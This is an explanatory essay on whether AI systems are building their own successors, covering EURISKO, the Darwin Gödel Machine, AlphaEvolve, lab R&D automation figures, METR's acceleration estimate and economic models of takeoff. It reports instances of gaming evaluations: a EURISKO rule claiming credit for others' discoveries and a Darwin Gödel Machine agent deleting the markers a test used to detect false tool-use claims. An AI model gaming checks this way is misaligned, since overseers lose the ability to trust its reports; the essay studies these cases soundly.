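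Claude's agents found bugs by comparing their compiler with GCC, which worked even on a kernel of millions of lines, but this comparison can't show that a compiler is more correct than GCC. Tests of speed don't have this limit, since anyone can time two programs. Carlini put one agent in charge of making the compiled code faster, but the code was still slower than GCC's unoptimised code. The agents could have measured every improvement, but they also had to think of changes that worked.

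## How far AI systems now build their own successors

A C compiler is of little use to the AI agents that wrote it. Other AI systems work on the software that runs and trains AI models, where a good change might help to build a better model. Such work can achieve at least three things:

1. It can improve a tool, such as a program that multiplies matrices.
2. It can improve the next system, so that a new model is more capable than it would otherwise have been.
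3. It can improve the ability to improve, so that the new system is better than the old one at finding further improvements.

A faster matrix program saves time immediately, but it leads to a more capable model only if developers use that time to train one. Even then, the new model may be no better at AI research than the last. To test whether models have become better at making such improvements, we could give the old and new models the same program, tests and budget, and compare how much each improves the program.

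In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use a similar division, which they take from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In weak recursive self-improvement, a system performs better but its method of improving stays the same, so the gains shrink. In the strong form, the method gets better too. They think no system in use has convincingly achieved the strong form.

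### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford, attempted the strong form in the late 1970s. His earlier program AM looked for interesting mathematical ideas by following about 250 rules of thumb. It started from sets and reached prime numbers, but found little after that. Lenat concluded that it needed new rules for its new subject. In his next program, EURISKO, the rules could also alter one another.

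In 1981 a fleet designed by EURISKO won the American national tournament for the war game Traveller. Lenat had reviewed the program's results after each night's run and discarded the poor ones, and he estimated that he deserved about 60 per cent of the credit and EURISKO 40 per cent. The program's ratings of its own rules were easy to inflate. One rule earned a high rating by listing itself as a contributor to discoveries that other rules had made.

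EURISKO eventually stalled too. Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) explains that AM and EURISKO became the usual examples of the "bootstrap fallacy", the supposed mistake of thinking that a machine could improve itself without limit. Hall doubts that we can generalise from them, because evolution also searches for something that works and then builds on it, and by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life.

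Lenat and John Seely Brown gave a more specific explanation in 1983. AM stored mathematical ideas as very short programs, and a small change to one often produced another meaningful idea. In longer programs, a small change usually produced nonsense.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Language models reduce this difficulty because they have learned from a great deal of code and can propose changes that have a fair chance of working. In May 2025, researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI used them to build the Darwin Gödel Machine, which replaces the proofs in Schmidhuber's design with tests. It works on coding agents, programs that let a language model read and edit files, and repeats four steps:

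1. It picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. At first the archive contains one simple agent.
2. A language model looks at tasks the agent failed and suggests a change to the agent's code.
3. The agent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports in which a fix has to pass the software project's own tests. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

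After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the first one. Some of its new features were simple, such as a tool that replaces a few lines of a file without rewriting the rest. Others changed how it worked, for example by having it write several fixes and choose the best. The researchers also ran two restricted versions:

| Version | Best score on SWE-bench |
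|---|---|
| The starting agent, unchanged | 20% |
| Each change builds on the latest agent, with no archive | 23% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39% |
| Full system, in which improved agents make the changes | 50% |

The 11-point difference between the last two rows is the most interesting result, because it suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents. The evidence is thin, though, because with about 200 tasks, chance alone could easily produce a difference of five points. Fixing bugs is also very similar to editing an agent's code, so we would expect an agent that gets better at one to get better at the other, but few other skills are this close to the work of building a successor.

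The language model stayed the same throughout, so the gains came from using it better. People set the benchmark and the rule for choosing agents from the archive. In a separate test, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect such claims, much as EURISKO's rule got credit for discoveries it hadn't made.

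Later systems changed some of the parts that earlier ones had kept fixed. According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, the Huxley Gödel Machine scores an agent by how well its descendants perform. This is closer to measuring the ability to improve, because an agent that fixes bugs well may be poor at producing better agents. The Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, but only within limited periods, so that the standard does not shift constantly. Zhang and colleagues find that practical systems of this sort still depend on outside tests to confirm that a change has helped.

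Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from May 2025, works on many kinds of program. A person marks the parts of a program that AlphaEvolve may change and supplies a function that scores the result. Google's Gemini models then propose changes, and later proposals build on the versions that scored well.

One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up a matrix multiplication routine that Google uses to train Gemini. Its version was 23 per cent faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1 per cent. The routine therefore took up only about 5 per cent of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved.

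AlphaEvolve therefore improved a tool used to build the next version of the models it runs on. But a 1 per cent saving hardly makes the next model more capable, and DeepMind's researchers called the gains moderate. They also said that such gains take months to feed into the next version of AlphaEvolve.

### Training a model beyond its teacher

An AI that trained its own successor might have to teach a model more capable than itself. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem using a weak language model as the teacher and a strong one as the student. The strong model learned a task from the weak model's answers, many of which were wrong. They measured

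share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is a score and the ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 75 per cent of the gap.

GPT-4 performed roughly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks after learning them from a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a much older model. It recovered much less of the gap between its teacher's performance and its own full ability when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people would prefer. GPT-4 could surpass its teacher because it had already learned much from its original training data, and the teacher's answers mainly showed it what the task was. A weak teacher can therefore bring out abilities in a stronger model, but only after somebody has built that model.

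Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company gave this research problem to agents running on Claude. Two human researchers had recovered about 23 per cent of the gap after roughly a week. The agents, which proposed ideas, tested them and shared results with one another, recovered 97 per cent.

The comparison favours the agents because they worked for 800 hours in total, while two people might manage 80 in a week. But the agents' computing cost only about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. More seriously, the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, although the agents designed every experiment.

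Reinforcement learning can also produce a model that surpasses its teacher, because the model is rewarded for any answer that passes a test, including answers the teacher could not have produced. AlphaZero learned chess this way, starting from random play. Developers now train language models on mathematics and coding problems by checking their answers automatically and adjusting the models to make successful reasoning more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this adds new abilities or just makes a model use its existing ones more reliably.

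In April 2025 a team at Tsinghua University, led by Yang Yue, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. Before training, the model solves an easy problem on 60 per cent of attempts and a hard one on 1 per cent. Training raises the success rate on easy problems to 95 per cent but lowers the rate on hard ones to 0.1 per cent, because the model has stopped trying unusual approaches.

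| | Problems solved on the first attempt | Problems solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 31% | 96% |
| After reinforcement learning | 48% | 61% |

Yue's team found this pattern in real models. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the originals on the first attempt, but the originals overtook them when both had many attempts. The team concluded that current methods mostly make a model favour solutions it could already find.

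Researchers at Nvidia disagreed the following month. They trained a small model for much longer and on more varied problems. The new model solved some puzzles almost every time that the original never solved, however many attempts the researchers allowed. In December 2025, a team at Carnegie Mellon University offered a partial explanation using artificial problems, which let them control exactly what a model had seen before. Reinforcement learning added real ability when the problems were slightly too hard for the model, but not when they were easy or far too hard.

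Bringing out an existing ability can also make new things possible. If a research task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 27,000 attempts. At 95 per cent per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. A developer with a reliable way to check the results could, in principle, keep running the first model until it succeeded, but few research tasks have a check that is practical to repeat thousands of times.

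### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang think that self-improvement requires introspection and that current language models lack it. They start from von Neumann's minimum level of complication and suggest that introspection is a similar threshold for AI systems. A system above this threshold can obtain an adequate description of itself, use it to simulate its own behaviour, and work out what to change.

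Kleene's second recursion theorem proves that programs can do this in principle. It holds that for any program Q that takes two inputs, there is a program p such that

p(y) = Q(p, y) for every input y.

In other words, p does what Q would do if given p's code. If Q simulates the code it receives and looks for improvements to it, then p simulates itself and looks for improvements to itself. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general method can decide whether a proposed change is an improvement. Compilers can't find every possible improvement for a similar reason.

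Zhang and colleagues say that current language models have "quasi-introspection". The models can monitor some of their own behaviour, but nothing suggests that they have full access to what they are made of, or the authority to change it. Zhang and colleagues present this as a judgement about how the models work, since Kleene's theorem does not imply it. They also cite experiments in which models revised their own answers without outside feedback and soon stopped improving or got worse.

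The threshold is a weaker obstacle to building successors than it may appear. A system that rewrites itself needs to know how it works, but a builder can make a successor without any description of itself. AlphaZero's developers built it without a description of their own brains. An AI that writes a better training program has to understand that program, but not what its own billions of parameters do. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents could read all the code they were changing but could not inspect the language model.

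### The laboratories' own figures

AI companies have published several measures of how much of their research AI does. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company concedes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the measure counts lines of code regardless of quality.

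Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

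The size of these gains depends on how slow the original code was, and Anthropic warns that full-scale training will not speed up nearly as much. But both models started with the same code, so the later one is clearly better at this kind of improvement. People still chose the goal and wrote the checks.

Choosing what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude what it would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. The figure for Opus 4.5, a model from five months earlier, was 51 per cent.

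These were moments when the researchers had chosen badly. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step had been good, Claude's suggestion beat the researcher's only about 20 per cent of the time. On these figures, researchers would have to choose badly at more than two thirds of such moments for Claude to make the better choice more than half the time.

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level that counts as leading, it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

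By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. (A Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March.) More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or higher, but none was at AL5, where an AI would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution by itself.

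In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This figure measures how long the agents ran, so eight hours spent on a failed idea count as much as eight hours spent on a successful one.

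People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Researchers ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any earlier month since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had far more computing power. The company's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

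Anthropic had described a similar weakness in June. It said Claude could already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, and engineers could give it a goal without telling it how to get there. But large gaps remained when Claude had to choose the goals itself. The company thinks this weakness may hold AI research back less than we might expect. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's leading models, arrive years apart.

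### Whether progress has sped up

If AI is improving the next system, models should be getting better faster than before. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, looked for evidence of this at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models from 12 August to 29 October, and interviewed staff. It published its findings on 5 November.

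METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Anthropic had published lower estimates in two models' system cards, which describe each model's tests and risks. The figure for Opus 5.5 comes from the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

| Estimate | Speed of progress compared with before |
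|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times, but no sustained doubling |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, from benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times (range: 1.3 to 3) |

METR's benchmark figure is higher than Haiku 5.5's mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, so the increase from 1.5 to 1.9 doesn't mean that progress sped up by that much in a few weeks.

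Progress could speed up for reasons other than AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident the company had not simply increased its training compute faster than before. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but warned that this number was very uncertain. On a simple reading, if the rate of progress had doubled, then without AI's help it would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate.

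METR gave two reasons why its estimate might be too high. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and models may be improving more slowly at other work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the report harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give competitors a roadmap (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's researchers also disagreed among themselves about some of the results.

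Dependence on company data is a general problem. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the available information as "patchy, voluntary releases" and says it is too limited to forecast how far automation will go. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that benchmarks may not reflect how much of their AI research companies have automated, and proposes other measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital.

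In surveys, staff report far larger gains than METR found. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and noted that people struggle to judge such things accurately.

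Even if the answer of 12 is accurate, the company could be moving only twice as fast. If AI made half of a project's work 12 times as fast but didn't speed up the other half, the whole project would go 1.85 times as fast. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research staff and had not crossed its threshold for a "dramatic" acceleration due to AI. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company seemed to have crossed this threshold after she read the November report. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

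### Who is doing the improving

AI's improvements to tools are the easiest to verify. AlphaEvolve's matrix routine runs faster than the old one, and anyone with the code and the right hardware could time it. It is harder to tell whether AI has made the next model more capable, because nobody can train the same model again without AI's help and compare the two. METR's estimate is good evidence that AI has done so at Anthropic, but we have to trust METR about data we can't see.

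In both cases people chose the goals, and at Anthropic they also supervised the work. METR found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mostly as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The builder here is therefore a company that uses AI, and none of its models is yet a successor that could take over the company's work.

The evidence that AI has helped build successors that are better at improving AI is more mixed. Mythos Preview is far better than Opus 4 at speeding up training code, and Claude wrote much of Anthropic's code in the year between them. But people directed that work, and speeding up training code is only a small part of building a better model. With very little human help, the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents became better at editing agents, but they could not change the language model that produced most of their reasoning.

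A doubling in the rate of progress doesn't settle the question either. Compiler B was twice as fast as compiler A, yet the third pass produced nothing better than B. Similarly, AI could double researchers' productivity once, after which models would improve at a faster but steady rate. If each new model made researchers more productive than the last one did, the rate would keep rising. METR thought AI's contribution was growing, which suggests a rising rate. It also saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about it several times during the investigation.

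## When a chain of successors continues and when it stalls

AI may be speeding up the work of building better AI, but a chain of successors that moves faster does not necessarily get further. How far it gets depends on how much more capable each successor is than its builder. We can write a chain as a rule:

aₙ₊₁ = f(aₙ)

Here aₙ is the ability of the nth system, and f(aₙ) is the ability of the best successor it can make. Chalmers calls these G and G′. Ability rises along the chain as long as f(aₙ) is greater than aₙ.

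### Equal gains, shrinking gains and gaps

The three invented chains in this table all start at a capability of 100. In one, every successor is 10 per cent better than its builder. In another, the gains start at 10 per cent and halve with each successor. In the third, a builder can make a successor up to 10 per cent better than itself, but no working design exists between 100 and 115, perhaps because a better system needs two new parts that are useless without each other.

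| Generation | Equal gains | Halving gains | Gap above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | None |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | None |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 | None |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 | None |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 | None |

With equal gains, ability doubles about every seven generations and eventually passes any level. If the gains halve each generation, every builder still makes a successor better than itself, but no system gets past 121.4, because each gain covers only about half the remaining distance to that level. A builder at 121.4 could make only its equal, so that level is a fixed point, like the compiler that translates itself into an exact copy.

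Ability can grow without limit even if each generation gains less than the last. Suppose the first successor is 10 per cent more capable than its builder, the second 10/2 per cent, the third 10/3 per cent, and so on. Ability then takes about 620 generations to double and roughly 640,000 more to double again. Diminishing returns may therefore stop a chain or only slow it down, depending on how quickly the gains shrink.

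Chalmers's proportionality thesis requires each gain to be at least as large, in proportion, as the one before. He uses the sequence of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent to show how it could fail. He concedes that we might doubt the thesis for all possible systems "all the way to infinity", but his argument doesn't need it to hold that far. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, 49 gains of 10 per cent are enough. He therefore suggests restricting the thesis to one type of system and to the first 100 generations or so.

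Chalmers also considers builders whose method can't keep producing more intelligent systems. He calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is probably extendible, since a developer can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer. Copying a human brain neuron by neuron is not extendible, because a more accurate copy is only more like the original. A builder that relied on copying alone would stop at human level, although the copies might help it find another method.

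### Kelly's rungs and hills

Gaps may appear anywhere in a chain. In The Technium, Kelly compares the levels of intelligence to a ladder with unevenly spaced rungs, some too far apart for a mind on the lower rung to reach the next. Suppose the rungs are at 100, 108, 117 and 135, and a builder can reach 10 per cent above itself. The chain gets to 117 and stops, because a builder there can reach only 129. The chain's last gain was 8.3 per cent, slightly larger than the 8 per cent before it, so nobody could have predicted the stall from the gains alone.

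Kelly pictures progress in building minds as a landscape of hills rather than a ladder, because he thinks minds can improve in many directions. A builder that accepts only improvements climbs until every small change would make the next mind worse, and it stalls there even if a much higher hill is nearby. On this view, further progress can depend more on the type of mind than on its power, and a less perfected mind may change direction more easily.

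Stockfish's developers made such a change when they adopted a type of neural network that a shogi engine programmer had invented. A stuck generation might also let its successor evolve, as Kelly's fifth kind of mind does.

Chalmers considers the possibility that humans are already on a local peak, or that their ability to create intelligence stops at exactly the human level. He finds neither very plausible. It would be a coincidence if the limit fell there, though we have seen too few kinds of mind to say much about where such limits are.

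### Generations and years

The rule is stated in generations, so we can't use it to work out how long a chain takes. Chalmers imagines that each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its builder and twice as fast. If the first needs two years to design the next, that one needs one year, the one after it six months, and so on. Infinitely many generations would then fit into four years, though he adds that physics would prevent this.

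If the first generation takes one year and each later one takes 10 per cent longer than the last, the gains are still 10 per cent per generation, but ability rises by exactly 10 points a year for ever. Even exponential growth can be slow. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest, which grows exponentially but too slowly to be called a wealth explosion.

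### Hall's question about universal minds

Nearly all computers can run the same programs if they have enough time and memory, a property called universality. Hall asks whether minds have something similar, a level of capability above which a system can improve itself without limit. Building a machine as intelligent as ourselves would show only that f(100) is at least 100, not that we have reached that level.

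Hall's arguments against universality begin with animals. Chimpanzees learn, but they will never build even a chimp-level AI, however long they work at it, and people may have a higher ceiling of the same kind. The history of AI also seemed discouraging when he wrote in 2007. Programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a fixed area, while programs with broader abilities had them because programmers had put them in. (Language models have weakened this evidence, since they pick up many unrelated skills from the same training.)

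Another argument is that a system needs a bias towards some patterns to learn quickly, but the stronger the bias, the more likely the system is to get stuck on a local peak. Hall replies that a community of learners with different biases can find what a single learner would miss.

On the other side, Hall cites Ray Solomonoff's proof that an ideal method of prediction can find any regularity in a string of symbols. No computer can carry out this method exactly, but Hall sees no barrier to ever better approximations. He also points to the Neanderthals, whose tools hardly changed in 100,000 years. He thinks a little extra intelligence can't explain the large difference between their record and ours, but a general ability to learn would.

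Hall finds the argument from the scientific community most convincing. A single scientist has a limited memory, becomes set in his ways and dies. Science continues after him, and when a field gets stuck, a maverick such as Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift, can get it moving again. Hall sees no upper bound on what science can learn. He argues that if people can build one machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of them, which would be universal.

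The continued progress of science is weaker evidence than it seems that a chain of successors can keep improving. A chain in which each gain is half the previous one also continues forever, but its total gain never reaches twice the first. Science has also grown by recruiting more scientists, so its record doesn't show what a community of fixed size could do. And a community might keep learning forever without producing better learners.

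Hall thinks the average person may be just below universality. If so, the machines would have to match research scientists, and many such machines would be needed. He concludes that unlimited self-improvement would start more slowly than people fear once it became possible.

### Chollet on civilisations, and two replies

Chollet also thinks communities matter more than individuals, but he concludes there will be no explosion. In his 2017 essay, which Yudkowsky quotes at length in his reply for MIRI, Chollet describes the brain as one part of a system that includes language, books, computers and other people. Improving the brain alone would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt without changing the rest of the line. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems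 using things such as technology.

Chollet adds that self-improving systems are already common and none has exploded. Manufacturing robots help make better robots, larger empires have more means to expand, and investors can reinvest their profits. He argues that in each case another part of the system becomes a bottleneck. He claims that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor greater than one at every step, which would rule out the chain with equal gains. His main example is science. He says physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950.

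Yudkowsky replies that a graph of world economic output refutes the claim about constant factors. People often find a way around a bottleneck, which is why the economy did not stop growing in 1200 for lack of wheat. He blames the slow progress of modern science partly on bureaucracy, and does not expect a single AI to have that problem. The economic example partly supports his point, but the economy has grown by at most a few per cent a year, with a growing number of people doing the work.

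Yudkowsky also disputes the claim that a single system cannot outdo a civilisation. Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of people who chose their moves together on an internet forum. After three days of playing against itself, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero had surpassed everything people had learned about the game. But Go has exact rules and a program can easily check who won, while most AI research requires experiments that take time. Yudkowsky allows for this, guessing that AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times as fast would progress about 50 times as fast.

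In a 2017 post on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with Chollet that high intelligence alone rarely gives a person much influence. But he thinks science has been accelerating because it uses its own results. Computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. He expects this to continue as people use better tools to build better ones, without anyone needing to simulate a population of geniuses.

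Barak accepts most of Chollet's account of how intelligence grows and disputes only the speed. They have not agreed on a unit of scientific progress, so it is hard to say who is right. Even a chain of successors whose gains never shrink will look linear if each generation takes longer than the last.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that an intelligence explosion requires intelligence to keep growing at least exponentially as it increases by orders of magnitude. He thinks predicting such growth is an extraordinary claim that needs much better evidence than anyone has offered. Growth that looks explosive often flattens out. For example, a 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but it is now about 8 billion.

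He also objects to Chalmers's comparison of Turing with the average person. The comparison draws on the very beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained, so it can't show that large gains would continue through many generations.

Thorstad's demand for evidence is fair against the claim that machines will far surpass us within months. It has less force against a slow chain of successors, which could pass human ability over a century without unusual growth. He grants that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what is known.

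His most important objection is that ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. The research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

AI might make up for the rising difficulty of research by supplying more researchers. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can speed up even as each improvement takes more work, provided that enough contributors work in parallel and reuse one another's results. Thorstad's partial answer is that the difficulty lies in the problem and remains whoever is working on it. The outcome depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty, which people can try to measure.

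Thorstad points out that bottlenecks limit the gain from any single improvement. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous, the whole process is only ten times as fast. But a tenfold speed-up would still be enormous, and the remaining tenth would then be the obvious thing to work on.

Finally, he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting. The number of transistors in the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

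This is a strong reason not to treat faster hardware as greater intelligence, but whether growth is linear depends on the scale. If a chess engine gains 45 Elo points with every version, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent, counting a draw as half a win, grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.3 per version. To find out whether a chain of successors speeds up, we need a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

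### Returns to research

Economists have one candidate. They start with the efficiency of AI software, which doubles when developers need only half as much computing to train a model of the same ability. The return to research is

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

when efficiency is growing steadily. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice every time research effort doubles. If r is 0.5, effort has to double twice for efficiency to double once. The fact that ideas get harder to find is already included, because it lowers r.

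To see why one is the dividing line, suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort doubles as well. If twice the effort also finds improvements twice as fast at any given level of software, and the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take:

| Return to research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
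|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

With a return of 2, the doublings come faster and faster until something else stops them. With a return of 0.5, each doubling takes longer than the last, but efficiency still increases by the same amount every year, which is the steady progress Chollet describes. A return below one is therefore evidence against an explosion, but it doesn't imply that efficiency has a limit.

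Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gather the evidence needed to estimate r. Research effort at the leading companies has roughly tripled each year, since their staff has grown two- or threefold and the world's supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Estimates of efficiency differ much more. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) and Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) studied pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Parker Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and Ho (2026) estimated progress for the whole process of making a model. If effort triples every year, their figures imply these returns:

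| Source | Yearly growth in efficiency | Implied return |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Ho | 10 times | 2.1 |

The estimates fall on both sides of one. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, used a similar range in 2025, from 0.4 to 3.6 with a middle value of 1.2. We cannot yet tell from these estimates whether fully automated research would speed up or fade.

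### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

The example of AIs doing all the research assumes that research grows in proportion to the number of researchers. But researchers have to test their ideas, and in AI this takes a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs.

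Suppose a company gets 100 times as many researchers but no additional computers. If the researchers can partly make up for the shortage by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones, research might go ten times as fast. But if every idea needs an experiment of a fixed size and the computers are already fully used, research will go no faster.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing, to estimate how easily one can replace the other. In one of their models the two can easily replace each other, and in another they hardly can. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

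Training may need more computing as well. Gundlach and colleagues found that better algorithms have helped large models more than small ones. An extreme version of this is

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A is efficiency and T is computing power for training. If T is 10, raising A from 4 to 10 raises capability from 40 to 100, but raising A from 10 to 1,000 does nothing more. A chain of successors with a fixed supply of computers would then stall, however clever its algorithms became.

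Another explanation, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected a growing supply of computers. With a fixed supply, they would have had reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small models. Nobody has tested this at the leading companies, because none of them has had to go long without more computers.

Revenue from a more capable model can also pay for the chips and data needed to build an even more capable one. This loop might sustain a chain of successors that better software alone could not, though chip factories and power stations take years to build.

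### The whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues ask what it would take for progress to keep speeding up with no further growth in human researchers or computers. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The condition is

r × (gain in research effort per point) × (points gained from efficiency) > 1

They set r at 1. From the past relationship between computing and scores, they estimate the last factor at about 6.5, which means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The middle factor then has to be at least 0.15, which means that each extra point has to increase research effort by about 15 per cent. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency gives just enough extra research to produce another doubling.

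They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when it was not clear that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later said Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9 per cent per point. The total gain would have had to be about tenfold to reach the threshold.

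The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes people's productivity, which is only one part of research effort. Both problems suggest the true figure is below 9 per cent. But Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, so an average since early 2025 may understate what the latest models add. In October, Anthropic employees reported a twelvefold gain from a more capable model, though this is also weak evidence.

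The result also depends heavily on r. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year while effort tripled, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9. If r is 0.8, the threshold rises to about 19 per cent. The calculation shows what has to be measured, but it's too uncertain to show that the loop is weak. In a note for METR in July 2026, two of its authors called the calibration a first draft and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

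Progress could also speed up for a while and then slow down. Some parts of AI development have limited room for improvement. If the code that runs a chip uses half of the chip's capacity, improving that code can at most double its speed. Or AI may improve only some of the necessary processes, until the others take up nearly all the computing.

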